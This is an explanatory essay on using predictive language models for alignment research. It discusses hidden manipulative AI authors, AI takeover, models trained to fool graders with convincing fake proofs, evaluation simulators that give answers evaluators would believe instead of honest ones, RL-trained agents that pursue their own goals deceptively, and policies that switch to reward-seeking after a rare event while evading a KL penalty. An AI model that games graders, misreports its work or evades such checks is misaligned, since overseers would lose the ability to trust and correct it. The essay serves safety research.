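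The procedure needs a good measure of quality. For proofs, the user can count how many Lean accepts. For research plans, a judge may reward confidence, and a condition can easily raise confidence alone, as shown by the title that made GPT-3.5 promise a full solution. The score could then keep rising after the ideas had stopped improving.

Even with a perfect measure of quality, the rule detects only the limit of the model's ability. If the model is strong enough to imitate a superhuman AI, the most likely author changes from a person to an AI at some point down the list, and the work improves as a result. A user who continues as long as quality improves would pass the probability floor without stopping. The rule protects users of weak models from needless risk, but users of strong models also need to estimate the floor and stop well above it.

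Hubinger and colleagues accept that careful conditioning has an upper limit. It might reach the best work any imaginable group of people could do, but anything better would almost have to come from an AI. On the strictest view they consider, a user shouldn't ask for anything better than people would probably produce anyway. That would remove most of the method's appeal, though a laboratory could still gain a lot from imitating thousands of ordinary good researchers at once.

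### How far can imitation go?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a broader objection in 2022. He considered imitating human researchers the best of the simple ideas for solving alignment, since it should do about as well as the researchers and might work faster. But he argued that it can improve humanity's chances only by a limited number of *bits*, where one bit means doubling a probability. If a predictor puts humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI at 1 in 32, making survival certain takes five bits, and at 1 in a million it takes about 20.

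The calculations above suggest that, with a prior of 1 in 10,000 for a hidden AI that can arrange anything, the floor for a single condition is about 13 bits. Keeping the AI's share of the outputs to 1% requires a condition with a natural probability of about 1 in 100, which is less than seven bits. Splitting the work across separate runs can provide more. Two independent steps of 1 in 1,000 total about 20 bits. With this prior, a single run conditioned on both would give a natural output only 1% of the time, while two separate runs would both give natural outputs 83% of the time. But nobody knows whether the alignment problem can be split into independent steps like this.

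Besides the risk of an AI staging events, Wentworth's argument concerns how a predictor *generalises*, meaning how it extends what it has learned to unfamiliar cases. A prompt for Wentworth's own posts from 2050 is useful only if the predictor can go well beyond the writing it has seen. If it does this too well, it may correctly predict that an AI takes over before 2050 and produce that AI's imitation of Wentworth. Nobody knows how much room, if any, there is between generalising too little and too much. Wentworth expected prompts for posts from the next few years to be much safer than prompts for posts from 2050.

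Excluding a takeover can also select for bizarre worlds. If the predictor thinks humanity has only a 1 in a million chance of avoiding one, most of the worlds that avoid it may do so because of something like an asteroid strike or alien intervention. Very few would contain researchers working in peace for thirty years. The user could describe the peaceful world in more detail, but every detail that rules out the bizarre ones also lowers the condition's natural probability. Lucassen and Hubinger's advice to use the broadest condition that works is sound, but when survival is this unlikely, even that condition may be too narrow to be safe.

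### Conditionals and counterfactuals

Wentworth traced this difficulty to the difference between a *conditional* (what else is likely given an observation) and a *counterfactual* (what would follow if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone). A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely.

A prompt conditions the predictor on an observation. Given a prompt in which no AI has taken over by 2050, the predictor may infer that a nuclear war prevented it. The user wants a counterfactual instead, with the same researchers and institutions as today but no takeover. Wentworth thought this would require changing the model's internal workings instead of its prompt. Researchers had already made simple changes of this kind with decent results, but Wentworth didn't trust the technique with anything as complicated as a world without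 a takeover.

A reader replied that language models already learn about counterfactual worlds from fiction, and that a good enough prompt should get the model to treat such a world as real. The response was that people in this world wrote all that fiction, so it contains only discoveries they could imagine. Conditioning on a future date is more promising, because the training data covers many years and a model could learn how writing changes over time. But if AI will take over in this world, the training data has no examples from a world where it won't.

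That response is strong but slightly overstated. All the training data comes from one world, but it covers countries that banned technologies, decades without computers and research groups with very different amounts of time and money. A model could learn from these how such conditions affect research and combine what it learned, much as GPT-2 combined facts from different experts. But it might not do this accurately for thirty years of discoveries. Nothing in the data would correct its mistakes, and the user couldn't easily recognise them.

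Other readers questioned whether such improbable conditions are needed. One pointed out that simulating thousands of today's best researchers in parallel would already be an enormous help. The predictor could generate ideas in their style, criticise them and pass the promising ones to real people, without a prompt that describes a safe 2050. Another reader distinguished how improbable a condition is from how hard it is for the model, since an exact list of wet and dry days is extremely improbable but easy to continue. This is a fair correction to any argument based only on counting bits, but it doesn't help with a solution to alignment, which is both improbable and hard.

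Another reader thought Wentworth's conclusions followed only if people were nearly certain of disaster. The reply was that the conclusions depend on the predictor's certainty, not people's. A predictor that can forecast decades of research could probably also predict confidently whether AI takes over, so its estimate might be close to 0 or 1 even if its users put the risk at 50%.

Wentworth would still have people try the method if very capable models appeared suddenly and nobody had a better plan. In that case, Wentworth would have the user ask for alignment research from the near future and read it before asking for research from further ahead, in case the predicted researchers warned against doing so.

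### Is the method safe only when the future already is?

Hubinger and colleagues worry that forecasts are safe only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway. The worry is justified for long forecasts but ignores timing, because only the period the predictor covers, including its starting point, has to be safe. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of an AI takeover at 90% by 2050 but only 1% by the end of 2028. A forecast for 2028 would still come from people 99% of the time, and getting two years of research early might help them avoid the takeover. The two-step plan shows the same thing, since it has a 9% chance in reality and a 45% chance when the predictor does the work.

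Delaying conditions can lengthen that period, and parallel runs can get more work done in it. Neither helps if the predictor assigns a high probability to a manipulative AI already existing. When n falls to 0.5, carrying out a plan in reality is always at least as good as asking the predictor for its results. The method is therefore most useful early on, while such an AI still seems unlikely, but early predictors are the least able to do the research.

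Using the method can make later runs riskier. If governments adopt surprising policies because a predictor recommended them, later training data will contain a stranger history, some of which a manipulative AI would explain. Other users may also be less careful. Although training a predictor is expensive, anyone with access to one can try a new prompt at almost no cost, so an employee planning for retirement could ask for share prices decades further ahead than the laboratory considered safe.

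## Can the training text be changed so that unlikely conditions are read as intended?

Users can choose their conditions carefully, but a developer who controls the training text can change what a predictor infers from those conditions. For example, the developer could change the text so that the predictor treats a future date as credible or assigns a lower probability to an AI author.

### Dates the predictor can trust

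Hubinger and colleagues think it quite likely that developers could train a model to predict the real future, even if models don't do so by default. One of their suggestions is to label every training document with its date and web address. A writer can put any date in a heading, but the label comes from whoever collected the document, so a novel from 2026 is labeled 2026 even if its heading is "2050".

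Suppose a predictor gives each document in its data a 1 in 100,000 chance of really dating from 2050, because data collection might continue until then, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an older page with a 2050 heading. A page with that heading is about 1% likely to be genuine. If the collectors add date labels and wrongly put 2050 on only 1 document in 10 million, a page labeled 2050 is about 99% likely to be genuine. But if the predictor gives no chance to collection continuing past 2026, it will treat even a very reliable 2050 label as a mistake.

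Hubinger and colleagues therefore want developers to commit to keeping every label in the training data as accurate as possible, and to make this obvious to the model. They think users could still put false labels in their prompts, since the model should learn how people gather its training data but not how they write prompts.

Users could also check the labels to see whether a condition has worked. Hubinger and colleagues propose inserting labels at random points in each training text, so that a user could stop anywhere and have the model generate one. If the model labels the page about P ≠ NP as coming from a fiction website in 2026, the condition has failed. The label is better evidence than a signature at the bottom of the page, because a forger would fake the signature too.

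Their other suggestion is to train on documents in order of date. Everything the model has to predict is then newer than everything it has learned from, so forecasting is its normal task. But nearly all of these forecasts reach only a moment ahead. Developers could leave long gaps in the data, but it has room for very few 24-year gaps. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model that reliably predicts the next minute could forecast much further ahead by repeating that step, though they think it is less likely to make long forecasts directly.

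Models seem to learn roughly what the current year is from their training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates the year a model treats as current from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the estimate differed from the year the training data ended by an average of 0.85 years. In one small model, the estimate moved from 2021 to 2023 between two stages of training, so developers can shift the year a model treats as current. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that models also keep a record of the order in which they learned things, even after long training on shuffled data. That evidence comes from further training of existing models, and it is still unclear whether the same happens when a model is trained from scratch.

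The two suggestions partly conflict. According to *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), shuffling the records doesn't change the overall training objective, but the year is much less useful for prediction within a chronological window than within a shuffled one. If every document in the current batch is from 2019, the label "2019" adds almost no information, so the model learns little about what labels mean. A developer who wants both would probably have to mix in some older text throughout.

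A credible date also doesn't make the forecast good. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models get steadily worse as the gap between their training text and the test text grows, and that the decline is greater when they train on earlier text and predict later text than the reverse. Models built to predict future text do somewhat better. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan trained models on dated documents to predict later ones, and these beat strong models that ignored time. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) describes a model that learns to predict both a document's contents and its publication date. Both results are still far from predicting the contents of a research paper from 2050.

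Even if labels work, a predictor that takes 2050 at face value has to allow for every AI that might be writing by then.

### Models that have read only old text

A developer could instead use only training text written before capable AI existed. A predictor trained on text up to 2015 would have learned about P versus NP, which dates from 1971, but not about any AI that proves famous theorems. The page would also need a new date. If it were still dated 2027, a good predictor would have to forecast twelve years of AI progress, and it would again predict AI authors.

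Suppose the page is dated 2016, and the predictor gives a 1 in 10 million chance that an AI had found a proof by then and a 1 in 10,000 chance that people had. The odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of people, whereas for the 2027 page they were 100 to 1 in favour of an AI. The earlier date also makes the hidden AI that arranges conditions less likely. If its prior falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the chance that it is the source of a condition with a natural probability of 1 in a million falls from 99% to 1%.

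Old text does not solve the problem of fakes, though. If the predictor gives a hoax or a mistaken proof a 1 in 100 chance of producing the same page, that explanation is still a hundred times as likely as a real proof by people. The output would be safer but probably just as worthless. Old text also includes stories about hostile machines, such as Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out nearly all of humanity.

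Telling a modern model to write as though it were living in the past may not have the same effect. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this gives convincing results. Further training on period text helped, but readers could still tell the output from genuine period writing. According to the paper, only training from scratch on period text is guaranteed to avoid anachronism.

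Several groups have now done this. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It was the largest such model its makers knew of in April 2026. To see how well it predicted the future, they measured how improbable short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Writing a page from 2050 requires a 2026 model to predict about 24 years ahead, as talkie did for events of the mid-1950s.

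Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same pattern in several historical models, including their own 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM. Llama 3.1, a modern model, assigned about the same probability to events from every period.

Later text is hard to keep out of the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their data with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but an early version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some leaks come from wrong dates in library catalogues, and others from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The best programs for reading scanned pages are AI models, which sometimes add modern facts to the text. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, web addresses and catalogue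 numbers.

Training such a model to be a chatbot can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training a smaller version answered in listicles. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their model's example answers from documents written before 1913 and limiting them to words from the source passage and a short list of grammatical words.

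Some attempts show no visible leakage of later information. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models whose training data ends at different dates. When the researchers asked for the next US president in a sequence, none of the versions they report named a president elected after its data ended.

### Have these models reached later discoveries?

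Researchers can use historical models to test the 2022 idea against known answers. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The nearest attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, as well as the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it didn't develop the idea further. Most attempts failed, and the model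 usually imitated the style of old physics texts.

Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text an easier task. They showed the models a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. The models solved a small share of the problems, which grew slowly with model size. All their correct programs were one-liners or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that shifts each letter of a message forwards by five places, and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

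We can infer little from these results about what a stronger model could do, because these models are weak in general. On a test of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43% right and talkie 56%, compared with 77% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters. Poor scans are one cause. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

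The gap is closing for more recent cutoffs. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters only on text available at a given date, and report that scale substantially narrows their disadvantage. This finding matters more for this method than the results for 1900, because a user who wants a proof in computer science needs a model whose data ends around 2015. Nobody has yet reported a test in which such a model was given the heading of a later breakthrough and wrote out the breakthrough.

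### Removing what AI systems wrote

A developer who doesn't want to give up a decade of text could keep the recent pages and remove only those written by AI systems. This would lower the share of AI-written text, and so the probability the model assigns to an AI author, but the filter would have to be extraordinarily good.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of pages in a recent web archive contain AI-written or AI-edited text. If a filter caught 90% of these pages and wrongly removed 5% of the others, the AI share would fall to about 3%. But if a page's quality were 100 times as common among AI pages as among the others, the chance that it had an AI author would fall only from 97% to 77%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter could miss no more than about 3 in 10,000 AI pages. Real detectors miss far more than that. Even talkie's filter let through text it should have removed, although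 it only had to recognise a text's date, which should be easier than recognising its author.

The average leak rate probably understates the problem. A filter is most likely to miss AI writing that reads like the work of an excellent human author, which is the kind of writing the user's prompt describes.

Even a perfect filter would leave everything people write about AI. Journalists report on AI proofs and mathematicians discuss them, so a predictor trained only on human writing would still learn that AI systems now prove famous theorems. It would also learn AI systems' ideas, because people repeat arguments they got from chatbots. A developer could remove these pages too, as Tice and colleagues did for one of their models, but by 2026 this would remove much of what people have written about recent mathematics.

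The predictor may also learn that a filter exists. Text that gets through the filter could come from a person or from any AI whose writing passes for a person's. Filtering therefore helps if AI text gets through by accident, but not against a manipulative AI, which would have every reason to write text that gets through.

Hubinger and colleagues raise the same worry about the broader proposal of removing whatever makes the user's condition implausible. For example, to make a ban on AI research in 2000 believable, a developer might delete every later AI paper from the training text. The predictor could then infer that the ban happened, or it could correctly infer that somebody deleted the papers.

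### Implanting a premise

Developers can also add evidence for a premise instead of removing evidence against it. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, one model writes thousands of documents as if a false claim were true, and another model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply the second model accepts the claim.

The researchers used 24 false claims, including one that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they wrote several detailed paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. A model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and academic papers from that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, separately for each claim on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

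A model can repeat a sentence it has only memorised, so Slocum and colleagues also gave the models tasks where the claim matters indirectly, such as writing the software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the claim by telling the models that their training had included something false, asking them to find the error in a text that made the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

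The results depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with. The researchers also searched a smaller model's internal activity for any simple signal that separates implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it survive pressure? | Could the researchers tell it from a truth inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly | No, for every claim tested |
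| Recent event within the data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly | No, for three claims out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often not | Yes |

The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model could point out the mistake.

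Prompts did much worse. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts for each claim, making them as persuasive as possible, and used the best one. The model would then act on the claim but often gave it up when challenged. This makes it less likely that the prompts of 2022 work, since they were meant to establish far stranger premises with a page of text.

By this measure, a breakthrough in 2027 is a fairly easy premise to implant, because it would come after the training data ends and so contradicts nothing in it. Jermyn's example of a worldwide research ban in 2000 is much closer to the false law of gravity.

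Implanting one premise at a time is slow, because each needs its own documents and training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any claim inside a special tag in the prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false claims, generated documents for each, and trained the model on each document with its claim in the tag above it. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that a claim is false.

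They then tested claims that weren't in the training data. An answer counted as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned, even in its reasoning, that the claim came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When users pushed back, the trained model was less likely to stand by a claim than models trained on a single claim were.

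It also did worse on events after its training data ended, which had been the easiest kind for Slocum and colleagues. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no information about such events and so attributes the claim to the prompt. This weakness is a particular problem for anyone who wants to condition on the future.

Further reinforcement learning, which penalised the model for mentioning the tag, raised the success rate on most tests. The researchers warn that this makes their measurements harder to trust, because the training rewarded nearly the same behaviour they measured. A model could learn to avoid mentioning the tag without accepting the claim. As a check, they looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity, and found them no more often for claims in the tag than for true statements.

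An ideal predictor would resist this technique. Forty thousand documents about an event that left no other trace are a strange observation, and the predictor would infer that they came from a developer who implants premises, or from an AI that wants the premise believed. The calculation involving the hidden AI would then start again. The technique works because real networks absorb much of what they read without inferring where it came from. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence that it works better on larger models and that it works even on models that know about it. They also have some evidence that their invented documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which a better predictor could use as a clue that the documents were invented.

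Implanting a premise also doesn't supply the content that would follow from it. A model trained to accept that someone has proved P ≠ NP still has to produce the proof. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the model supported its false claim by inventing authorities and dismissing the truth as outdated. A model trained to accept that a proof exists might well invent one in the same way. Implanting seems more useful for the background to a request. For instance, a developer could try to implant the belief that data collection continues until 2050, which date labels need in order to work.

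### Asking what is true

With all these changes, the predictor's task is still to predict what someone would write. The research organisation LawZero's Scientist AI, the design by Bengio and colleagues that separates claims from facts, is instead meant to answer whether a statement is true.

Before training, a program converts raw sources into statements. Most sources become records that a certain author claimed x in a certain place on a certain date. The program may record x itself as a fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a completed computation, or a proof. Every other factual statement becomes an unknown, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the records together.

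Training then compares the predictor's answers only with this fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested because training neither rewards nor penalizes it for the effects of its answers, such as whether people like them or whether they turn out to be useful.

Under this design, the page about P ≠ NP becomes a record that a journal's website carried an editor's note on 6 December 2027. The user asks for the probability that P ≠ NP, given that record. Suppose the predictor starts with Aaronson's probability of 96%, or odds of 24 to 1. Hoaxers and careless referees can produce such a note whether or not the theorem is true, so suppose the note is only three times as likely if the theorem is true as if it is false. The odds then rise to 72 to 1, a probability of 98.6%.

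If the note is likely a hoax, it is therefore only weaker evidence. The predictor never has to continue the page, so it doesn't produce its answer by imitating a hidden author.

However, the user gets only a probability, not a proof, and mathematicians were already fairly sure that P ≠ NP. To get a proof, the system would use a second component, which Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer. It proposes relevant statements, such as the steps of a possible proof, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. This spares the user from describing an improbable page, but the Explainer still has to find the idea behind the proof, which mathematicians have failed to find since 1971.

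A separate program checks each answer before releasing it. It uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely a specified harm becomes if people see the answer than if they don't. If the increase is above a set limit, the program releases nothing.

### What the safety theorem covers

This arrangement fails if the predictor is dishonest and rates harmful answers as safe. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are very rare among those that training could start from and that training doesn't steer towards them. The second assumption is why training has to ignore the effects of answers.

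The rarity assumption is intuitive because, to do serious damage, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If 40 separate answers each had an even chance of being wrong in the required direction, the probability that all 40 would be wrong that way by accident would be about one in a trillion.

That figure requires the errors to be independent. A predictor with one mistaken belief about, say, how computer viruses spread could underestimate harm on all 40 questions. The paper says its theorem doesn't cover such cases, or other honest mistakes due to missing data or too little computing power. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or every agent that someone might build around one.

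The design has two further gaps that matter for improbable conditions. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has adversarially selected the observations in the data, but the hidden AI of the earlier sections does this. The design keeps that AI from writing the answers but assumes that it hasn't tampered with the evidence. The distinction between truth and testimony also depends on a program that sorts sources into claims and facts, and the paper gives no finished algorithm for it.

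### What the impossibility result proves

Hubinger and colleagues designed their method for the case where nobody knows how to get a model to report what it knows. Asking a predictor for the truth raises this problem again. Christiano's team had named it *eliciting latent knowledge* and illustrated it with the diamond that may or may not still be behind the screen.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They divide the facts about a situation into those the developers can observe and those they can't, which they call *latent*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Developers can't directly reward honesty about latent facts, so an evaluator scores the answers using its best guess. The alternative to an honest model is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives whatever answer the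 evaluator would believe.

In one of their examples, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Suppose the engineer misses a type of bug that occurs in 5% of the programs. An honest model that spots the bug scores 95%, while a simulator that has learned to predict the engineer's labels scores 100%. The first theorem generalises this to any evaluator who makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict. In all such cases, every model that always earns the best possible score is a simulator.

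The second theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code too subtle for any engineer to judge correctly. During training, the honest model and the simulator give the same answers and so get the same scores. If the training method selects models only by score, it may produce either one.

The theorem shows that no method of this kind can guarantee an honest model. It doesn't show that a simulator is likely, or that honest models are impossible. A method might do better if it looks inside the network or happens to favour honest models because they are simpler. Friedl and colleagues hope to see work on feedback from a model's internals. They assume that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be in reality.

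They write that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their predictor doesn't train on an evaluator's opinion of its answers, and limiting facts to measurements, computations and proofs should keep mistakes rare. This helps mainly with the first theorem. The second still applies if a predictor that has learned "x is true" and one that has learned "the sorting program would record x as a fact" fit the data equally well and training doesn't favour either. It also isn't obvious that the wrong predictor would be rare, because a single habit would produce all its errors.

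An experiment from July 2026 shows that a model can fit observations without finding what produced them. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the systems, but it came up with a different, wrong law for each one.

The two readings of "true" hardly differ for P ≠ NP. A predictor that has learned "a proof checker would accept a proof of this" would mislead the user only if the statement is true but has no proof. But developers have no proof or measurement to put in the data for the statement that a certain plan will keep a very powerful AI under control. The nearest examples are trials on weaker systems and the judgement of reviewers. A predictor that has learned to anticipate the reviewers' judgement will rate a plan highly if it would fool them, and the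 developers may not be able to tell from those examples that this has happened.

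## Does the argument still apply after reinforcement learning?

Few people now use a plain predictor. AI companies train it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces outputs, a person or program gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A developer who wants proofs can reward proofs instead of prompting the model with an invented journal page from 2027. But in theory, training a predictor on a reward can have the same effect as conditioning it on an observation, so reinforcement learning may not avoid the problems of improbable prompts.

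### How a reward sets a condition

An ideal model trained only to maximize reward would produce the highest-scoring text every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward perfectly matched what people want, because a second-best answer would always earn less reward. Real systems have shown a milder form, becoming repetitive and less fluent.

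Developers therefore often add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. The KL divergence measures the distance. For each text the new model might produce, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the text has become, then average over the new model's outputs. If a model always gives an answer that originally had a probability of 1 in 1,000, it has moved ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, called nats. Training then aims for the highest value of

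average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible model gives each text the probability

original probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is older than today's language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If "ideal model" stands for the probabilities in the formula, the training objective can be rewritten as

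β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ ideal model)

Training can't change the first term. The second is zero when the new model matches the ideal one and negative otherwise, so the new model does best by matching it.

The formula is Bayes' rule with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A smaller β makes that evidence stronger. Training is most like prompting when the reward is pass or fail and failing rules a text out. Training then removes the texts that fail and keeps the relative probabilities of those that pass, just as a prompt removes every text that doesn't begin with it. Generating many texts from the original model and throwing away the failures would give the same result.

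### A proof and a convincing fake

Suppose the original model, when asked to prove a hard theorem, writes a sound proof one time in a million and a convincing fake one time in a thousand. The rest of the time it gives up or writes something obviously wrong. A human grader who can't spot the fake gives both kinds of proof a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Training then multiplies the probability of each kind of proof by the same number, so the fake remains a thousand times as likely as the sound proof, whatever the value of β.

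A proof checker such as Lean would reward only the sound proof. The table shows the ideal result for each grader at two penalty strengths.

| Grader | β | Sound proof | Convincing fake | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human who can't spot the fake | 0.1 | 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| Human who can't spot the fake | 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | almost 0% |
| Proof checker | 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% | 98% |
| Proof checker | 0.05 | 99.8% | almost 0% | 0.2% |

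With the human grader, more training pressure produces more fake proofs. Sound proofs also become about a thousand times as common as before, so the developer might see real progress in a few cases without noticing that most of the apparent improvement comes from fakes. With the checker, the same pressure produces a model that nearly always succeeds. For the sound proof to become as likely as the fake, its reward has to be higher by β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

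The same calculation applies to the hidden causes behind a text. In the ideal result, training multiplies each possible author's weight by the average of exp(reward/β) over the texts that author would write. Suppose the original model attributes 1 research plan in 10,000 to a manipulative author. If this author's plans always score 0.9 and honest plans always score 0.4, a β of 0.1 raises the manipulative author's share to about 1.5%, and a β of 0.05 raises it to 69%. This can happen with an ordinary prompt, as long as the grader scores the manipulative author's plans higher.

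### Why nobody can read the condition

People can read a prompt, notice that the volume number doesn't match the year, and argue about who might have written it. A reward gives them no such text to examine. The developer knows that the trained model produces the kind of text that the grader scored highly on the training tasks. The model may have shifted towards imitating careful mathematicians, people who know what graders like, or an AI that wants approval. If all of them would have earned the same reward in training, the developer can't tell from the reward which of them the model has learned to imitate, even though they might behave very differently on a new task.

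A reward is easier to assess than a prompt in one respect, because the developer can measure the probability of the condition, which is how often the original model succeeded. If it succeeded in 1 attempt in 50, exact conditioning on success can make any bad outcome at most 50 times as likely, by the same bound that applies to prompts. But the bound holds only in this ideal case, and for each task separately. A real network uses the same weights for every task, so it may learn one general character from thousands of tasks, and the success rate on any one task doesn't measure how unusual that character is.

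It is also uncertain whether a model is still a predictor at all after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training may leave a predictor that has in effect been conditioned, which Hubinger and colleagues call the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*. It may instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues its own goals. If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a reward that sets a safe condition. If the model has become an agent, changing the condition may not stop it from pursuing its goals, perhaps deceptively.

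*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls it plausible but uncertain that a model trained with reinforcement learning is still a predictor conditioned on something, and describes two ways this hypothesis could fail. First, a model needs some machinery for planning to predict people. Training for helpfulness might first get it to predict a helpful person, then remove everything about that person except the planning. Second, the condition might be so complicated that a simple agent fits the training better. The network has to store the condition set by a reward in its weights, whereas a user supplies a prompt. An agent with a simple goal could instead work out what earns reward as needed.

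Starting from a real predictor helps most against the first failure. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training, or using a KL penalty, so that the model still needs its general predictive ability. Neither method works as well against the second failure, where the agent is the easier solution to find.

### Where training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of a perfect training run, but in a real run the model learns only from the outputs it produces. If a sound proof has a probability of 1 in a million, it probably won't appear in 10,000 attempts, while about ten fakes will. Even a grader who rewards only sound proofs would then have nothing to reward. Developers can get around this by training the model on easier problems first, which may make the harder proof more likely. How well this works depends on how the network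 generalises, which the formula doesn't cover.

Developers also don't always use the penalty in the form the proof assumes. According to Hubinger and colleagues, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. In one experiment they discuss, training with the penalty produced more measured reward for the same distance, but no more of what the researchers actually wanted. A common training algorithm also imposes a similar restraint by limiting how far the model moves at each step.

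Without any restraint, the objective favours neither the fake proof nor the sound one if both earn the top reward. But training is likely to find the fake first because the model produces it more often.

Korbak and colleagues separate two kinds of failure. The reward can describe the wrong target, as when a grader accepts fakes, or training can fail to reach the right one. The first is hard to avoid with human graders. In the studies they cite, pairs of annotators agreed only 68% to 72% of the time. They also admit that their Bayesian account doesn't explain some observations, such as why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one large experiment.

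### When the imitator can't rule something out

A KL penalty is supposed to keep a model close to behaviour that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that it may not do this if the original model only predicts what trusted people would do.

Suppose the people would never take some action, but the predictor is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new model that takes the action 1 time in 1,000 incurs no penalty, since it matches the predictor exactly. Yet its KL divergence from the people is infinite, because they never take the action. Reinforcement learning can even make the action common, for a penalty of at most 6.9 nats.

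The problem is worst in new situations, where the data can't show what people would do. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses the universal prior, which favours short programs. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event E first occurs, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Until E happens, no data can distinguish the two programs. The second is longer only by the instructions needed to recognise E and to look for high-reward actions.

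Their Theorem 1 limits the cost of exploiting this. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Once an unprecedented event E has occurred, then for any target value v below the best achievable one, some policy exceeds v at a total KL cost, in bits, of no more than about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ)

Here U is the measure of success, ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the search code. The last term is hard to interpret, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. But adding up rewards takes very little code, and many new events are easy to describe.

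If the total penalty were 30 bits, the imitator would have to assign the switch a probability of about 1 in a billion. The model incurs this penalty once and can then pursue reward indefinitely. Over a million tokens, the penalty averages 0.00003 bits per token, so someone who looks only at the per-token penalty could miss the switch.

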